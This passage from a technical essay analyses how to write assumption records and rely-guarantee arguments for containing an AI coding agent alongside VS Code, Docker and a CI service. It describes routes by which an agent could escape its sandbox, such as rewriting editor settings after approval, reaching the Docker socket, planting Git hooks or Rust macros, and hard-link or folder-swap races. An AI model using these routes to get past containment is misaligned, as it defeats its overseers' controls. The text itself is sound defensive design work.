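- **Owner:** a person who answers for the assumption and has the authority to act on it.
- **Evidence:** what supports the property so far, and how much support it needs.
- **Refuted by:** an observation that would show the property to be false.
- **Expiry:** the date or change after which the evidence no longer counts.
- **If it fails:** the likely damage and the immediate response.

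The second half of the evidence field comes from *Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018), which distils the practice of analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA). An assumption is either valid or invalid, but a designer may not know which, so the paper assigns each assumption a level of confidence, such as low, medium or high, and a threshold that the confidence has to reach.

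Each record should cover one property. If one record contains the assumptions that the daemon refuses the agent's requests and that it limits shared folders, a failed test of one assumption leaves readers unsure whether the other holds.

### A record for the editor

Suppose the developer uses VS Code, Microsoft's editor, which can open a folder in Restricted Mode. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation, this mode "tries to prevent" automatic code execution by disabling or limiting AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions.

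| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | VS Code, with the release number and build identifier from its About window. Workspace Trust is on, and the developer has trusted neither the project folder nor any folder above it. Automatic updates are off. A list of installed extensions is attached. |
| Property | While the folder is in Restricted Mode, neither the editor nor any program it starts runs code from the folder or a command that a file there specifies. |
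| Agent behaviour | The agent writes anything to any file in the folder, including settings, even while the editor has the folder open. |
| Dependent claims | Agent-written content runs only in the container or on the CI service's temporary machines. Agent-written content cannot read or change other files on the workstation. |
| Owner | The developer, who controls the settings and can stop using the editor |
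| Evidence | The vendor's description of Restricted Mode; no tests yet. Confidence is low and needs to be high. |
| Refuted by | A harmless test program in the folder runs when the developer opens, views or saves a file. |
| Expiry | Any change to the editor, its extensions or its trust settings; otherwise 30 days |
| If it fails | Agent-written code runs with the developer's permissions. Close the editor, disconnect the workstation and replace every key stored on it. |

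A weak version of the assumption would be "The project opens in Restricted Mode." At least three editors have a mode with that name, and it does different things in each. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust* guide for extension authors, the editor disables any extension that declares nothing about trust. Theia, which can also run VS Code extensions, loads those that declare nothing. Zed's mode blocks project settings, tasks, language servers (programs that analyse code) and MCP servers (programs that give AI models tools), according to its *Worktree Trust* documentation. The weak version would be true of all three editors, but testing one would provide little evidence about the others.

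Even for VS Code, other software may require the developer to turn off the setting that the weak sentence describes. *Important notes and limitations of MCUXpresso Tasks automation framework*, from the chipmaker NXP, tells users to start VS Code with Workspace Trust disabled so that NXP's extension can manage projects without asking them. Anyone who followed those instructions would no longer have the configuration in the record, so the evidence would not apply.

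The property field uses "runs code" rather than "starts a program" because a code checker may load a rules file from the project, and in some checkers that file is itself a program. The agent's code could then run inside a helper that the editor was supposed to start. The record also omits the earlier wording about the developer approving "the current version" of the settings. Workspace Trust records a decision about a folder, and the documentation gives no reason to think that changing a file would prompt the developer to decide again. Leaving the folder untrusted is inconvenient, but it avoids relying on a new prompt.

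### A record for the daemon

The second program is Docker's container daemon, which takes requests through a socket, a connection point that other programs on the machine can open. The daemon runs with root (administrator) privileges unless the user chooses Rootless mode.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | Docker Engine, with its release number and whether it runs in Rootless mode. The agent's container does not share the socket, and the daemon does not listen on any network address. |
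| Property | The daemon carries out no request from a process in the agent's container. |
| Agent behaviour | The agent becomes root inside the container, looks for the socket under any file name, and tries every network address it can reach. |
| Dependent claims | The agent cannot change its container's boundary, start another container or reach files outside the project folder. |
| Owner | Whoever administers the workstation |
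| Evidence | The settings of the running container, copied after it started; no connection attempts yet. Confidence is medium and needs to be high. |
| Refuted by | A process in the container gets any reply from the daemon, even its version number. |
| Expiry | Any new container, change of settings or Docker update |
| If it fails | The agent may be able to change any file on the workstation. Disconnect the machine and rebuild it, because its logs may no longer be accurate. |

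The weak wording is "Only trusted users can control the daemon," which is close to Docker's own advice. It is good advice for administrators, but the safety case needs a statement about requests, not people. According to Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, the socket belongs by default to the root user and the docker group. If someone shares the socket with the agent's container, a root process there may pass the ownership check. The agent could then start a container with the workstation's whole disk mounted in it, even if every person with access is trustworthy.

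This record doesn't cover requests that the editor sends because of something the agent wrote. Those requests need a separate record because both the property and the test would be different.

### A record for the CI service

A hosted CI service may not show its customers a version number. The developer can record the settings and the date, but the service may change the next day, so the expiry is short.

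| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | The hosted CI service, with the date and a copy of the repository's settings. The repository has no stored keys and inherits none from the organisation's account. |
| Property | No build of this repository receives a stored key, or a temporary access token that can do more than read the repository's code. |
| Agent behaviour | The agent writes the build instructions, asks for keys by name, and has its code search the build machine. The developer pushes all of this from the developer's own account. |
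| Dependent claims | Agent-written content cannot read or use stored keys. |
| Owner | Whoever administers the repository's CI settings |
| Evidence | The copy of the settings; no test build yet. Confidence is medium and needs to be high. |
| Refuted by | A test build finds a key, or uses its token to change anything. |
| Expiry | Any change to the settings or an announced change to the service; otherwise seven days |
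| If it fails | Someone may be able to publish software or read data under the project's name. Stop all builds, cancel the keys and check where they were used. |

"The CI service keeps keys secret" is a weaker wording, because a service can encrypt its stored keys, hide them in logs and show them to no employee, yet still supply one to a build that sends it to a stranger. The stronger wording also includes temporary tokens because some services create one for every build, and a developer who had deleted all the stored keys might not think of that token.

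The property covers every build, not only those that run agent-written content, because the service cannot identify such content when the developer pushes it.

### Bare assumption or supported claim

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, use the term "trust assumptions" for statements that an analyst accepts without further argument. They note that every security argument contains at least one, namely that the parts of the world left out of the analysis will do no harm.

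Their main example is a program that should show personnel data only to human resources (HR) staff. Their attempt to prove that it does fails because nothing in the design connects a request with the person's job. They consider three fixes. A guard could keep everyone else away from the computer, the program could check credentials, or the analysts could assume that all users work in HR. They call that assumption "dubious at best" and add the credential check.

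The new proof depends on the premise that anyone with valid credentials works in HR. Haley and colleagues support this premise with a separate informal argument, which rests on three smaller trust assumptions. They also list rebuttals, such as the possibility that a member of the HR staff is dishonest. If nobody answers a rebuttal, the argument implicitly assumes that the event it describes will not happen. They answer the rebuttal about dishonest staff by logging every use of the credentials and emailing the HR director when someone uses them outside the department.

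For a containment claim, a reasonable rule is to leave a condition as a bare assumption only if the agent cannot affect whether it holds and an independent reviewer would accept it without evidence. Any other condition is a claim and needs support. "No colleague tampers with the workstation overnight" can usually stay an assumption. "Memory changes only when a program writes to it" fails the rule, even though it sounds safer. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads its own memory so rapidly that bits change in memory it has no permission to write.

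All three recorded properties are claims under this rule, because the agent writes the files the editor opens and the code the CI service builds, and it can search for the daemon's socket. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each property should be a goal, with the hollow diamond for unfinished work beneath it until somebody runs the tests. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), each property can be a side-claim.

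One of the eight assumptions, that the daemon gives containers access only to folders the developer has listed, should not appear in either form. According to Tenable, Docker lets users share a host directory, even the root of the disk, with a container without limiting the container's access to it. The assumption is false in Docker's default configuration, so the developer has to change the design.

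### Common Criteria and the 2026 sandbox format

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, formally records assumptions about the operational environment in its central document, the security target. The security target also describes the threats to the product and the organisation's policies, and it divides the solution into objectives for the product and objectives for the environment. Every threat, policy and assumption must trace to at least one objective, and the author must justify each link. The conclusion is that the product and the environment counter the threats if both meet their objectives, which has the same form as Zave and Jackson's entailment.

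The standard never lets an author assume anything about the product's own behaviour, because checking that is the evaluators' job. Evaluators accept assumptions about the environment without testing them, although they may notice that one is unrealistic. Customers can check the environment in other ways, for instance by choosing a firewall that has passed its own evaluation. The reasons given are practical, including the time and money needed to examine everything.

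This division of labour is clear, but it is wrong for a contained agent. If the sandbox is the product, the editor, the daemon and the CI service are all environment. When a supplier provides no evidence for evaluating a component, the author must place the component in the environment and add an objective that it "works as intended". An editor that runs commands from project settings may meet that objective. Product requirements must also be written in a standardised language, for precision, while environment objectives can be in ordinary prose because nobody will evaluate them. In the example deployment, most of the precision is needed in the environment objectives. One of the standard's sample assumptions is that the product is the only application on the workstation apart from the operating system, which would be false once the developer opened an editor.

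A format from June 2026 puts more weight on tests. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use "sandbox" for any bounded environment in which people test an AI system, including simulators and supervised trials. A claim in their format identifies the sandbox and the system, the assumptions, the interventions that can stop or limit a run, and the measurement procedure. It then states the property that the system satisfied over a specific set of tests, with a qualification about uncertainty and validity. The write tests from the four-line safety case might become:

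> In this container, the agent's processes changed no file outside the project folder during the listed attempts. The kernel logged every write, and a monitor would have ended the run after a forbidden one. The result assumes the log is complete and the list includes every kind of write the agent can make. It does not cover other kernel versions or programs outside the container.

The conclusion about real use is a separate statement, and the tests support it only as far as the assumptions are justified. Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into six kinds. Fidelity assumptions concern how well the test environment represents the real one, and coverage assumptions concern which events and attacks the testers tried. Observability assumptions identify what the monitors cannot detect. Containment assumptions state how much harm is possible during a test, transfer assumptions justify applying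 the result elsewhere, and governance assumptions specify who reviews the evidence. Singh and colleagues argue that writing assumptions down gives a counterexample "a precise target". The "refuted by" field has the same purpose.

They also limit what a reader may conclude. Reviewers grade the evidence on each dimension that matters as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treat an unclear grade as absent. For a deployment claim D, the limit is

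L(D) = min e(d)

where e(d) is the grade on dimension d and the minimum covers every dimension whose failure alone would defeat D. One of their worked cases concerns agents that complete tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. The logs may be complete and the tests repeatable, so both of those grades can be strong. But if there is no evidence that permission checks would contain an agent with access to real accounts, support for the claim that it can use them safely is absent, whatever the success rate. The grades are the researchers' own judgements about hypothetical test set-ups, and strong grades throughout would not prove a system safe.

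This improves on Common Criteria for the example deployment, because missing evidence about the surroundings lowers the conclusion. The format is still too coarse to replace the assumption record. The editor's behaviour would fall mostly under transfer, along with every other difference between the test and real use. Singh and colleagues ask for version records of the test environment, but their format has no field for who is responsible for an individual assumption, when it expires or what to do if it fails. Common Criteria is better at making an author show that each threat is addressed. A developer could sensibly use Common Criteria's tracing for the whole case and the 2026 format for each test, with the assumption records connecting them.

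### Does a longer list make anything safer?

One objection is that writing assumptions this way only changes who gets the blame. Filling in nine fields doesn't change how the editor behaves, and a company that sells an agent with forty assumptions may mainly have made its customers responsible when one of them fails. Common Criteria permits something close to this, since the evaluation assumes that the customer's environment is correct.

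Loscocco and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that design work moves trust assumptions without eliminating them, and they call this "trust relocation". The aim is to move the assumptions to mechanisms that deserve the trust. If every process on a computer protects its own data, the designer needs assumptions about every process. If one central mechanism enforces access rules for all of them, the designer needs fewer assumptions and has only one component to examine.

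Writing an assumption down can also reveal that it has stopped being true. Loscocco and colleagues give the example of a company that adds wireless access to a wired office network. The old design assumed that only company computers had access to the traffic, which was reasonable when an outsider needed a cable. Anyone nearby can receive a radio signal, so the assumption fails and the designers have to add encryption. The evidence that writing assumptions down helps in general is thin. Loscocco and colleagues say their search for unsupported assumptions has exposed flaws before systems went into use, but they give no figures and describe the benefits as difficult to quantify.

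Their stopping rule answers the objection better. It treats a design as complete only when confidence in each assumption exceeds the threshold set for that assumption. Confidence in all three assumptions recorded above is still below their thresholds, so under this rule the developer may not yet rely on the containment claim. A list of assumptions can make a system safer if it blocks deployment until somebody runs the tests, but it is just a disclaimer if the company can deploy with every entry unsupported.

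Who has to check an assumption also matters. An agent's vendor can test an editor's Restricted Mode once for all its customers, while each customer would have to repeat the test and might not know how. Customers are better placed to check their own settings, such as whether a container shares the daemon's socket. In its conditions of use, the vendor should therefore ask customers only for things they can check and change. The objection is correct if the vendor instead asks them to vouch for how someone else's editor behaves internally.

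## Matching what each program relies on to what the others guarantee

Each assumption record describes only one program. Even if every record is accurate, the programs can fail when run together, because one may rely on something that no other program guarantees. Rely-guarantee reasoning finds such mismatches by comparing specifications before the programs run together. It comes from Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), which deals with programs that run at the same time and change the same data.

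In an older method for such programs, by Owicki and Gries, engineers proved each component correct on its own and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. Jones objected that this final check could expose a mistaken assumption after people had built other work on it. A better method would let them compare the specifications first and then develop each component separately. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives a related principle, that combining proofs should require knowing only what each one establishes. This suits the example deployment, where the developer knows roughly what the editor does but cannot prove anything about its source code.

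### Four conditions instead of two

For a program that runs alone, a precondition and a postcondition are enough. The precondition P describes what must be true when the program starts, and the postcondition Q describes what is true when it finishes. Jones added two conditions for programs that share data:

- The **rely condition R** limits the changes that others may make while the program runs.
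- The **guarantee condition G** limits the changes that the program itself makes.

P and Q each describe a single state, meaning the values of all the data at one moment. R and G each relate the state before a change to the state after it. We write x for the value before the change and x′ for the value after, so x′ = x means that x does not change, and t′ ≤ t means that t never rises.

*Explicit stabilisation for modular rely-guarantee reasoning* (Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson, 2010) defines when a component satisfies (P, R, G, Q). If the component starts in a state that satisfies P, and others make only changes that R allows, then it must make only changes that G allows, and if it finishes, the final state must satisfy Q.

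P and R are assumptions about the surroundings, while G and Q are obligations on the component. Jones points out that if an assumption fails, the specification no longer restricts what the component does.

One of Jones's examples is a search for the first element of an array that passes some test. Suppose the array has eight elements, and those at positions 4 and 7 pass. One task checks the odd positions and another checks the even ones. They share a variable t, the lowest passing position found so far, which starts at 9, just past the end. Each task relies on the array staying the same and on t never rising. Each guarantees that it will not change the array and will change t only to a lower position that passes.

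Even this small program can break its guarantee. The odd task finds position 7 and checks that 7 is lower than the current value of t, which is 9. Before it can store the 7, the even task stores 4. The odd task then stores 7, raising t from 4 to 7. In Jones's solution, a separate task holds t and does the comparison and the store in one uninterrupted operation.

### Stability under interference

A fact that a program has just checked may stop being true when another program makes a change. An assertion p is stable under R if no change that R allows can make it false:

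p(σ) ∧ R(σ, σ′) ⇒ p(σ′), for all states σ and σ′

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". After the odd task stores 7, the assertion t = 7 is true but unstable, because the even task may lower t to 4. The assertion t ≤ 7 is stable. When both tasks have finished, t ≤ 7 and t ≤ 4 are both true. Since t can hold only a passing position, it must be 4.

A reviewer needs to consider only one change at a time. *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) proves that if an assertion is stable under a relation, it is also stable under any number of repeated steps of that relation. This is useful when an agent may write to a folder thousands of times in an unpredictable order.

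The more interference a program must tolerate, the less it can usually guarantee. Wickerson and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds 1 to x. If x starts at 5 and nothing else changes it, it ends at 6. If other programs may raise x at any time, the strongest possible guarantee is that x ends at 6 or more. No single specification in the ordinary method yields both results, so a proof made for one environment may be useless in another. Similarly, the promises an editor's maker can keep when only the user changes a project's settings may be too strong once an agent can rewrite those settings.

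### The parallel rule

The parallel rule combines two components that run at the same time. Höfner (2023), in *Rely-Guarantee*, gives it in nearly this form, where ∨ means "or" and c1 ∥ c2 means that c1 and c2 run together:

If c1 satisfies (P, R ∨ G2, G1, Q1)
and c2 satisfies (P, R ∨ G1, G2, Q2),
then c1 ∥ c2 satisfies (P, R, G1 ∨ G2, Q1 ∧ Q2).

The first premise is about c1. While c1 runs, programs outside the pair may make any change that R allows, and c2 may make any change that G2 allows. Because c1 has to work despite both, its rely condition is R ∨ G2. The second premise is the same with the components exchanged. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) explains that the pair's rely condition covers only changes by programs outside the pair, while each component's also covers changes by its partner.

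The conclusion joins the guarantees with "or" because each step belongs to one component or the other. It joins the postconditions with "and" because both components have finished. One component may finish first, so its postcondition has to be stable under whatever the other does afterwards.

A vendor normally specifies an editor without knowing what will run beside it. Suppose the vendor has shown that c1 works under a rely condition R1. The developer can still use that result if

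R ∨ G2 ⇒ R1

because c1 then tolerates every change it will actually meet. Jones calls the part of this check that concerns the partner coexistence: each component's guarantee has to be at least as strong as the other's rely condition. "Stronger" here means allowing fewer changes. The search tasks pass, since a task that only ever lowers t cannot violate t′ ≤ t.

### Why the sandbox and the editor do not match

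Suppose the developer has told the editor to trust the project folder, so that it applies the settings stored there. Five symbols are enough to describe the situation:

- **s:** the settings in the project folder
- **f:** the other files in the project folder
- **b:** the container's boundary, meaning the list of folders it can write to
- **o:** everything else on the workstation, apart from the container's temporary files
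- **u:** the settings the developer last chose, which start one code checker and ask for no change to the container

The developer changes settings through the editor, so those changes are the editor's steps, and they update s and u together. The condition that only the user changes the settings therefore means that every step by anyone else must leave s unchanged (s′ = s).

| | Agent in its sandbox | Editor |
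|---|---|---|
| Precondition | b lists only the project folder | s = u |
| Rely | b′ = b | s′ = s |
| Guarantee | b′ = b and o′ = o | b′ = b, and the editor starts only programs that u names |
| Postcondition | None about the folder's contents | s = u |

R is the assumption that every other program leaves s and b alone. The sandbox's side of the check succeeds because the sandbox relies on the boundary staying the same, which both R and the editor's guarantee ensure.

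The editor's side requires the agent's guarantee to imply the editor's rely condition:

(b′ = b ∧ o′ = o) ⇒ s′ = s

A counterexample shows that this is false. Before the step, s names the developer's code checker. Afterwards, s names a program that the agent wrote, while f, b and o are unchanged. The step satisfies the agent's guarantee because the agent wrote only inside the project folder, but it violates the editor's rely condition, so the developer cannot apply the parallel rule.

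A failed implication does not always lead to harm, since a program may never make some of the changes its guarantee permits. In this case it can lead to harm, as in the earlier scenario where the agent changes the settings after the developer has approved the folder. The condition s = u is true at the review but is not stable under the agent's guarantee. The editor then starts the agent's program, which runs outside the container and can change o.

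Both programs met their specifications throughout. The sandbox kept the agent's writes in the folder. The editor's specification restricts the editor only while nobody else changes the settings, and somebody else changed them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a paper on confining coding agents, tests this kind of handoff, in which a confined agent writes a file and the developer's editor or another tool acts on it later.

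The implication would hold if, for example, the sandbox made the settings read-only or the editor ignored them.

### How a coarse description hides the mismatch

An engineer might describe the project folder as a single item, d. The sandbox then guarantees that the agent changes nothing except d, and the editor tolerates changes to d because developers often edit files with other tools, so the two specifications match. The conflict appears only when someone divides d into settings, s, and other files, f, and notices that the editor tolerates changes to f but not to s.

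Jones ran into the same problem in a later version of the search program. This version replaces t with two variables, one for each task, and uses the smaller of the two wherever the earlier version used t. The guarantee carries over easily, but the rely condition doesn't, because each task now needs its own variable to stay unchanged while the other task runs. That doesn't follow from the fact that the smaller value never rises. Jones concludes that engineers have to repeat the coexistence proof after adding detail, because the new version depends on properties that could not be expressed in the old one.

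A safety case needs the same repeated check. Its first draft may reasonably treat the folder as one item, but the check must be redone once the analysis names individual files. Git, which the eight assumptions missed, is another example. Nobody can write the condition that the agent must leave Git's settings and hook scripts alone unless the model represents them separately from ordinary code.

### The hand-off to CI

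The CI service builds the code after the agent has finished, so the parallel rule is the wrong one for it. The rule for running one component after another is simpler. If c1 has precondition P1 and postcondition Q1, and c2 has P2 and Q2, the key check is

Q1 ⇒ P2

The second component's precondition must hold when the first component finishes. The overall precondition must also imply P1, the first component's precondition, and the two postconditions together must establish the overall result.

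Suppose the CI service is safe to use only if the build instructions are the ones the developer approved. The agent's postcondition doesn't cover the folder's contents, so it does not imply this precondition, and the hand-off fails too. Somebody can fix this by comparing the pushed instructions with the approved ones after the agent has stopped and before the CI service runs. The result stays true if nobody changes the pushed copy. The same comparison would not protect the editor, because the agent could change the settings afterwards.

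If any of the agent's processes keeps running during the review, the agent has not finished. That process can still change the folder, so the parallel rule applies again. The developer can avoid this by comparing the pushed copy, provided the agent cannot push changes of its own. If the developer returns the test results to the agent for another round of work, they have to repeat the comparison afterward.

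How much needs checking depends on what the CI service relies on. If the earlier record for the service is accurate, preventing key exposure requires no precondition about the build instructions, because there are no keys to expose, however bad the instructions are. Preventing other hazards may still require a precondition about them.

Coarse descriptions also cause problems when programs run in sequence. Jones describes two modules that run one after the other and exchange a set. A designer later represents the set as a list, and the second module's new version needs the list in order. The first module's original specification could not have guaranteed that order, because a set has none. Similarly, the description "the agent delivers code and CI builds it" is too coarse to express a requirement for particular build instructions.

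### Who enforces the agent's guarantee

Telling the agent not to touch the settings would not repair the editor mismatch, because the instruction doesn't prove that the agent will leave them unchanged. If every agent step satisfied s′ = s, the agent's guarantee would imply the editor's rely condition, and the parallel rule would apply. But a guarantee condition covers every step the component takes, including steps after it misreads an instruction or follows a malicious one in a file.

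Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make the same point about agents that spend money or handle documents for someone. Instructions are text, and text cannot make an agent comply. Training can make compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. Their design puts the agent inside a program that performs an operation only after checking a proof that it respects the agreed limits. They prove that the limits hold for every agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions that do not mention the agent. (Their reusable modules also state what they require from other services, which is close to a rely condition.)

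For the example deployment, the component in the parallel rule should therefore be the sandbox with an arbitrary program inside it. The developer has to show that the sandbox blocks every forbidden step, whichever program tries to take it. The agent's good behaviour may make an attempt less likely, which is useful, but it cannot supply G.

Enforcement also has to cover every process through which the agent can act. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies a project to a temporary folder, and its file tools reject any path outside that copy. This guarantees that those tools read and write only inside the copy, regardless of the model's output, but it doesn't restrict what they write there. Ark separately checks the form of each patch and asks the user to approve it.

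The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code covers only part of the agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), command hooks, helper commands and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. The built-in file tools also run outside it but follow permission rules. Enabling the sandbox therefore gives a developer a guarantee only about the commands it wraps. To claim o′ = o for the whole agent, the developer would need to put everything in an outer container or establish separate guarantees for the parts outside the sandbox.

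### Arguments that run in a circle

Suppose the developer has changed the sandbox so that the agent cannot write to the settings. The sandbox and the editor now depend on each other. The sandbox protects the settings as long as the editor has not asked the daemon to change the container's boundary. The editor leaves the boundary alone as long as the agent has not changed the settings. Write M1 for "the agent never changes the settings" and M2 for "the editor never changes the boundary". The sandbox satisfies "if M2 then M1" and the editor satisfies "if M1 then M2". These two conditionals do not prove M1 and M2, because they also hold when both are false.

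Ordinary logic doesn't let us conclude M1 and M2 from the two conditionals, because both conditionals are also true when M1 and M2 are both false. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, call the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular" and unsound in general, but show that it works for safety properties of separate processes.

In this field, a safety property is one that a program can violate only at some particular moment. "The agent never changes the settings" is an example, because any violation is a specific write. The circular argument works here because if either program ever broke its guarantee, there would be a first forbidden step. The agent could not have taken that step, because the boundary was still correct beforehand and the sandbox would have blocked the write. The editor could not have taken it either, because the settings were still the developer's,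 so the editor had no instruction to change the boundary. Since neither program can be the first to break its guarantee, both guarantees always hold.

Misra and Chandy published a rule based on this idea in 1981, for processes that communicate by messages. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) restates it using specifications of the form r | h | s, where h is a process and r and s are conditions on the trace, the finite sequence of messages so far. The condition s must hold before any message. For any later trace, if r held at every earlier point, s must hold at every point up to and including the present one.

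Now connect several such processes into a network H. Let R be all their rely conditions together and S all their guarantees. To show that the whole network satisfies R0 | H | S0, it is enough to prove two implications:

S ⇒ S0
(R0 ∧ S) ⇒ R

The first implication means that the separate guarantees together establish the promise made for the network. The second means that every rely condition follows from the guarantees and R0, which is what the outside world provides. The proof is by induction on the number of messages. All the guarantees hold at the start. If they and R0 have held so far, then by the second implication every rely condition has also held, so every guarantee still holds after the next message.

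*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) builds the step-by-step argument into the meaning of a specification. Let E be what a system assumes about its environment, and M what the system guarantees. Instead of "E implies M", the paper uses a stronger statement, written here as E ⊳ M, which means that for every moment n, if E has held through n, then M holds through n + 1.

The extra step matters when two things can happen at once. If M only had to last as long as E, both programs could violate their guarantees in the same step, with neither failing first. E ⊳ M rules this out because both assumptions held until that step, so both guarantees must hold through it. In practice, the stronger form is no harder to meet, because a program could satisfy only the weaker one by predicting that its environment was about to violate E.

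Their Composition Theorem covers any number of components and also allows for some properties that are not safety properties. Where every condition is a safety property, it comes to the following. Each component i satisfies Ei ⊳ Mi, and the developer wants to show that the whole system satisfies E ⊳ M. The developer has to prove two things:

1. E and all the guarantees M1, …, Mn together imply every assumption Ei.
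2. If E has held up to some moment, the guarantees together imply M for at least one step longer.

Each proof assumes that all parts of the system are present and behave correctly, so the circularity does not recur. In the editor example, E1 is M2 and E2 is M1, which makes the first proof trivial.

The properties also have to belong to different processes. If M1 and M2 were the same property M, each program would satisfy "if M then M", which is true of any program, yet we could still use the rule to conclude M. Both the agent and the editor may be able to write to the settings, so "the settings never change" is too vague for M1, which has to be about the agent's steps.

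### Why the same argument fails for liveness

A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Abadi and Lamport show with two one-line programs that circular reasoning can fail for such properties. The variables c and d both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

The circular argument is correct for the property "always 0". Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable is 0, so both stay at 0. The argument fails for "eventually 1". Suppose the first program sets c to 1 if d eventually equals 1, and the second sets d to 1 if c eventually does. Each program still meets its conditional guarantee, but when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever. There is no first violation, because at every moment a 1 could still come later.

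A containment case can contain the same mistake. Suppose the daemon will stop the container once the editor has closed the folder, and the editor will close the folder once the container has stopped. Both programs meet their guarantees, but each waits for the other, so the container never stops.

A deadline turns a promise to act eventually into a safety property. For example, "the daemon stops the container within ten seconds" is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the ten seconds run out. A deadline also shows why the circular argument fails in the two-variable example. The first program can guarantee c = 1 at step 10 only if d = 1 by step 9, which needs c = 1 by step 8, and so on back to the start, when both are 0. The containment claim is mostly about what the agent can never do, so circular arguments for it are often sound. Claims about responding to an incident need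 a time limit or a separate argument that somebody acts first.

Stark's own rule takes the second approach. It requires that, in every possible run, each cycle of mutual dependence contain at least one condition that holds in that run. One of his examples is a ring of processes that pass a token, where a process may enter a restricted section only while it holds the token. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), McMillan later introduced a rule for circular reasoning about liveness.

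### Rely conditions that nobody wrote

No vendor published the rely condition in the editor's table, and commercial programs rarely have one in writing. By Jones's defaults, a program with no stated rely condition relies on nothing changing, and a program with no stated guarantee may change anything. Two programs with only these defaults never coexist, since "may change anything" does not imply "nothing changes". The defaults are a sensible starting point for unvetted software, but they reject almost every useful combination, so the developer has to replace them with better conditions.

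Documentation is one source of information about what a program relies on, but it tends to describe features and leave out what interference from other programs they tolerate. A page may explain that an editor applies project settings without mentioning what happens if another program changes them during use. Testing is another source, but a test shows only how the editor responded to the changes that someone tried.

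When the evidence is unclear about how much the editor tolerates, the stricter rely condition is the better choice. It may make the check fail unnecessarily, which gives the developer some extra work, but assuming that the editor tolerates more than it really does may let the check succeed when the combination is unsafe.

A correct guess can also become wrong after an update that seems to change nothing. Abadi and Lamport give an example with two processes that compute a greatest common divisor by repeatedly subtracting the smaller of two numbers, a and b, from the larger. One process compares a with b and subtracts b in a single step. In a more detailed version, the process first copies b and later subtracts the copy. If b changes in between, the process subtracts an old value, so this version relies on b staying the same whenever a is larger. The other process happens to guarantee this.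 Similarly, an editor might read the settings once before an update, but afterwards read them once for the developer's approval and again to apply them. It would then have a new rely condition, that the settings stay the same between the two reads, and the release notes might not mention it.

Jones wrote that the 1983 method so far applied only to a narrow class of problems, and it did not yet handle deadlock, where programs wait for one another forever. By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their Composition Theorem only to toy examples. Formal work is becoming much easier, and Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the historic burden of writing specifications and proofs by hand. But an easier proof still needs a true premise about the editor, which the developer has to get from the program itself or from its maker.

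An inferred rely condition therefore belongs in an assumption record, with an observation that would refute it. If the developer believes the editor tolerates any change to the settings after approval, the refuting observation could be that another program changes a settings file while the folder is open and the editor starts the program named in the new version without asking.

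## Changing the design when an assumption cannot be supported

The sandbox lets the agent change anything in the project folder, but the editor assumes that only the developer changes the settings there. Both descriptions are accurate, so more testing will not resolve the conflict, and the developer has to change the design. The developer can restrict what the agent writes, make the editor treat the agent's files as data, move the editor inside the sandbox boundary, or put a checked transfer between the agent's files and the developer's. Each change either makes the editor's assumption true or removes the need for it, but also creates a new assumption.

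As before, s stands for the project's settings, f for its other files, b for the container's boundary, o for everything else on the workstation, and u for the settings the developer last chose.

### Restricting what the agent may write

The smallest change is to make the settings read-only inside the container. This adds a clause to the agent's guarantee, and the implication becomes

(b′ = b ∧ o′ = o ∧ s′ = s) ⇒ s′ = s

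which is true because the conclusion is one of the premises. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this control as mandatory. It says that an agent must not be able to write to configuration files anywhere, even with the user's approval. Zed applies the same rule to Git's subfolder: its agent cannot even request write access, because hook scripts there would run outside the sandbox.

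The new assumption is that s includes every file that can make an outside program run something. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists many such files, including Git hooks, CI instructions, build files, editor tasks and the settings of AI tools. The agent needs to edit some of these files. In a JavaScript project, for example, one file lists both the libraries the project uses and the scripts that run when somebody installs the project. If that file is read-only, the agent can't add a library.

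For some projects, no list of settings is enough. A project written in Rust can contain procedural macros, which are code that runs during compilation. Zed points out that rust-analyzer, a common helper program for editors, builds and runs these macros outside the sandbox. A macro is ordinary source code, so it belongs to f, which the agent has to change to do its job. The guarantee that the editor starts only a helper the developer chose still holds, but the agent's code runs on the workstation anyway. Such a project also needs one of the other repairs.

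The restriction must also protect the files themselves, whatever name the agent uses for them. A hard link gives a file a second name, and Docker warns that if a file outside a shared folder has a hard link inside the folder, an agent can change the file through that link. Zed describes a race condition in which an agent swaps an approved folder for a link to another folder just before the sandbox starts. The agent has only a few hundred microseconds to make the swap, but it can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command.

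### Treating the agent's output as data

The developer can change the editor's rely condition instead. Suppose the editor takes instructions about which programs to run only from the developer's own settings, stored outside the project. It no longer needs s to stay the same, only u, which is now part of o. The implication becomes

(b′ = b ∧ o′ = o) ⇒ u′ = u

and the agent's original guarantee is enough to satisfy it. The editor's old postcondition, s = u, has to go, because the agent can make it false at any time. The editor's guarantee also has to become stronger: whatever the folder contains, neither the editor nor its helpers may run code from it.

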